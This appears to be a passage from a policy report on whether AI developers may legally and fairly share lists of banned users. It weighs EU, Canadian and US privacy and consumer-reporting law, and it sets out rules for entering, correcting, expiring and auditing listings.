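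Regulators have long treated blacklists as a distinct risk. In a 2002 working document, the EU's data protection authorities applied the duties of accuracy, notice and access to blacklists, under the law that the GDPR later replaced. In the Netherlands, a company generally needs a permit from the data protection regulator to share data on offences with other companies through a blacklist.

Hashing the identifiers would not exempt the list from the GDPR. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient that can't identify anyone from it. The ruling might help an intermediary that holds only hashed identifiers, but it would help a developer much less, because the developer checks the list to identify its own customers.

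Listed people also have rights over their data. A company that gets someone's data from another company must normally tell that person within a month, unless doing so would seriously impair the purpose of using the data. The person can ask for a copy, a correction or erasure, though the company may keep the data if it has strong enough grounds. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that corrects or erases a record to inform every recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A shared list with no way to send out corrections would therefore create legal as well as practical problems.

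Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a free chatbot account may not be significant enough, but losing a tool needed for work might be. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice found that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. By analogy, the operator of a shared list might be responsible for a match score that members follow automatically. No court appears to have decided this for AI accounts.

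The Digital Services Act also requires a hosting service that restricts a user's content to give clear and specific reasons, according to the European Commission. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify" a user of its reasons. It is uncertain how far the Act covers private chats. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some features of Claude.ai as within the Act's scope. In April 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether ChatGPT counted as a very large search engine, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026).

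### Canadian privacy law

Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, normally requires consent to disclose personal information. It allows disclosure without consent to investigate a breach of an agreement or of the law, or to prevent fraud, if asking for consent would compromise that work. Breaking a developer's terms is a breach of an agreement, so two developers investigating the same reseller could probably exchange records.

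These exceptions are harder to apply to a permanent list. The Act requires every use or disclosure to have a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and a record that a company shares in case it proves useful may not support any particular investigation. A separate exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security fits a warning to the police much better than an entry on an industry list.

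The Act also requires companies to keep information accurate and, where appropriate, to pass corrections to others who have it. British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec have their own laws for private companies. Quebec's law requires a company to tell people when software alone has made a decision about them, and to let them present their case to a member of staff.

### American law on communications and consumer reports

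The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a developer can disclose a lot unless a particular statute or its own promises prevent it. The Stored Communications Act might do so, although the judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT.

If the Act applies, its text resolves much of CNAS's question about customer records. A provider may give a private company records such as names and payment details, but generally may not disclose the contents of communications. The law defines contents to include information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning", so an entry reading "asked how to culture anthrax" might count as contents even though it quotes nothing. An entry reading "broke the weapons policy" is safer but less informative. Whether a hashed prompt counts as contents is debatable.

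The Act has exceptions for consent and for protecting the provider's own rights or property. A developer could ask for consent in its terms of service, though a court might doubt that users had agreed to something so broad. The second exception is a poor fit for a warning that protects only another company.

A shared list might be a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but the question is unsettled. The Act covers organisations that regularly assemble information about people's character, reputation or way of life for others to use in deciding on credit, insurance, employment or certain other transactions. It includes organisations that work on a "cooperative nonprofit basis", but excludes a company's report of its own dealings with a customer. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover a developer that tells another about its own ban, but it might cover a body that collects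 and distributes six developers' bans.

The list's operator could argue that the list provides security information and is not used to decide eligibility. A rejected customer could reply that the Act also covers legitimate business needs in transactions started by a consumer, such as opening an account. The closest parallel is ChexSystems, a consumer reporting agency that tells American banks about customers whose accounts other banks have closed.

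If the Act applied, the operator would need reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy and would usually have to investigate a dispute within 30 days. It would have to drop most negative information after seven years. A developer that refused someone because of the list would have to tell that person and name the operator. These duties protect individual consumers, so they would not cover a startup listed as a company.

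### The arguments for and against wide sharing

Supporters of wide sharing argue that a ban does very little to protect the public if the banned user can switch to another developer the same day. Sharing can also connect warning signs that no single developer would act on, and it helps small companies, which can't afford large investigation teams. Supporters can accept some wrongful refusals because those can be reversed, while a mass killing can't. This argument is strongest for a few grave threats and weak for spam, which each company can handle itself.

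Civil-liberties objections start from the harm of being excluded. No AI Lockout compares AI tools to libraries and argues that people now need them to take part in school and work. Losing every large supplier at once, rather than just one, is closer to a punishment than an inconvenience, and private companies would be imposing it without a hearing. People who know that one developer's suspicion can affect their access everywhere may also stop asking about drugs, extremism or computer security, even when they have good reasons to ask. Once a list exists, governments and companies may want to use it for other purposes, such as vetting employees.

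Powerful people could also try to get their critics listed. OpenAI's *Tort Report* (2024) describes accounts that apparently used its models to write complaints against Vietnamese independent media on Facebook and YouTube. The complaints had not succeeded when the report came out, but they show that people will use AI to file false reports in bulk.

Models that people can run on their own computers weaken the arguments both for and against a shared list. IBTimes UK describes a security consultant, Matt Brown, who used one to study his propane tank's gas monitor. Someone on a shared list could still use such a model, so exclusion would be less complete than critics fear, but the list would also do less to stop a skilled attacker.

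Civil-liberties and safety advocates disagree much less about a short list of serious cases than about a general list. Few civil-liberties advocates defend a right to keep asking for help with nerve agents, and including people who used a VPN would do little for safety.

### Rules for entry, notice and correction

A lower threshold for entry would catch dangerous people sooner but would also list more innocent people. A developer can reasonably ban a user on weaker evidence than it would need to share the ban. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic banned biologists who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work, though it could not tell whether they meant any harm. One had wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus. Closing the accounts was defensible, but listing the researchers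 as bioweapons suspects would have claimed more than Anthropic knew. A fair entry would describe the conduct and state that the intent was unknown.

Attaching evidence to a listing lets the recipient reach its own conclusion, but it may expose private conversations or dangerous instructions. A short summary on the list is a reasonable compromise if the developer that made the listing keeps the originals for appeals, because outside reviewers need them. Appeals Centre Europe reviews social media companies' decisions. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) found that in the vast majority of account suspension cases, the platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the relevant content.

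*Human review* before sharing would stop many software errors from spreading, but spending five minutes on each of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans would take 950,000 hours, or more than 1,000 people working full time for six months. If only one ban in 1,000 qualified for the list, about 13 people could spend an hour on each in the same period. Developers could also wait two days before sharing anything that isn't urgent. That delay would have given OpenAI time to find the accounts it wrongly suspended in June before other companies heard of them.

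Without *notice*, a listed person often cannot discover a mistake. No AI Lockout says that Anthropic banned its founder's father without naming the rule he was accused of breaking, and that no person answered his emails during three to four weeks of appeal. This is one family's account, but somebody in that position has nothing specific to contest. However, telling a reseller exactly how it was detected would help it avoid detection next time. Developers could give the general reason and withhold technical details, or delay notice for a fixed period during an investigation.

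*Expiry* protects people who have changed and strangers who inherit an old phone number, but a patient offender can wait for a listing to lapse. Identifiers and judgements could expire separately. A phone number might lapse after a year, while a finding of attempted mass murder would last much longer. Renewal should require a person to review the case again, because otherwise software will renew every listing.

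Correcting a listing is easiest if members query one current list and never keep copies, because a single change then reaches everyone. But the list's operator might learn who each developer's new customers are, unless the system uses private matching. If members keep copies, each should have to confirm every correction and stop using entries it can't update. A reversal that covers a whole group, as in June, should also reopen appeals that reviewers rejected before anyone knew of the fault. If one developer refuses someone because of another's record, that person needs to be able to complain to either company, since each could otherwise send them to the other.

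A list of flagged checkpoints also needs a way to correct errors. Its file hashes usually don't identify anyone, so privacy law matters less, but an entry for a deepfake model may name the person it depicts, and a leaked list would help people find the model. Uploaders should be able to appeal, too. Hugging Face's policy commits the company to participating in good faith in out-of-court dispute settlement under the Digital Services Act, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

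*Outside audit* gives the public a reason to believe the error rates, but it requires letting outsiders read sensitive files. Independent review on a fairly large scale is possible. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* counts tens of thousands of eligible disputes and decisions across five European bodies, whose decisions do not bind the platforms. But an auditor of a shared list should also re-examine entries that nobody has contested. The auditor would need the power to remove a wrong entry at every member, because members could ignore a recommendation and leave the person listed.
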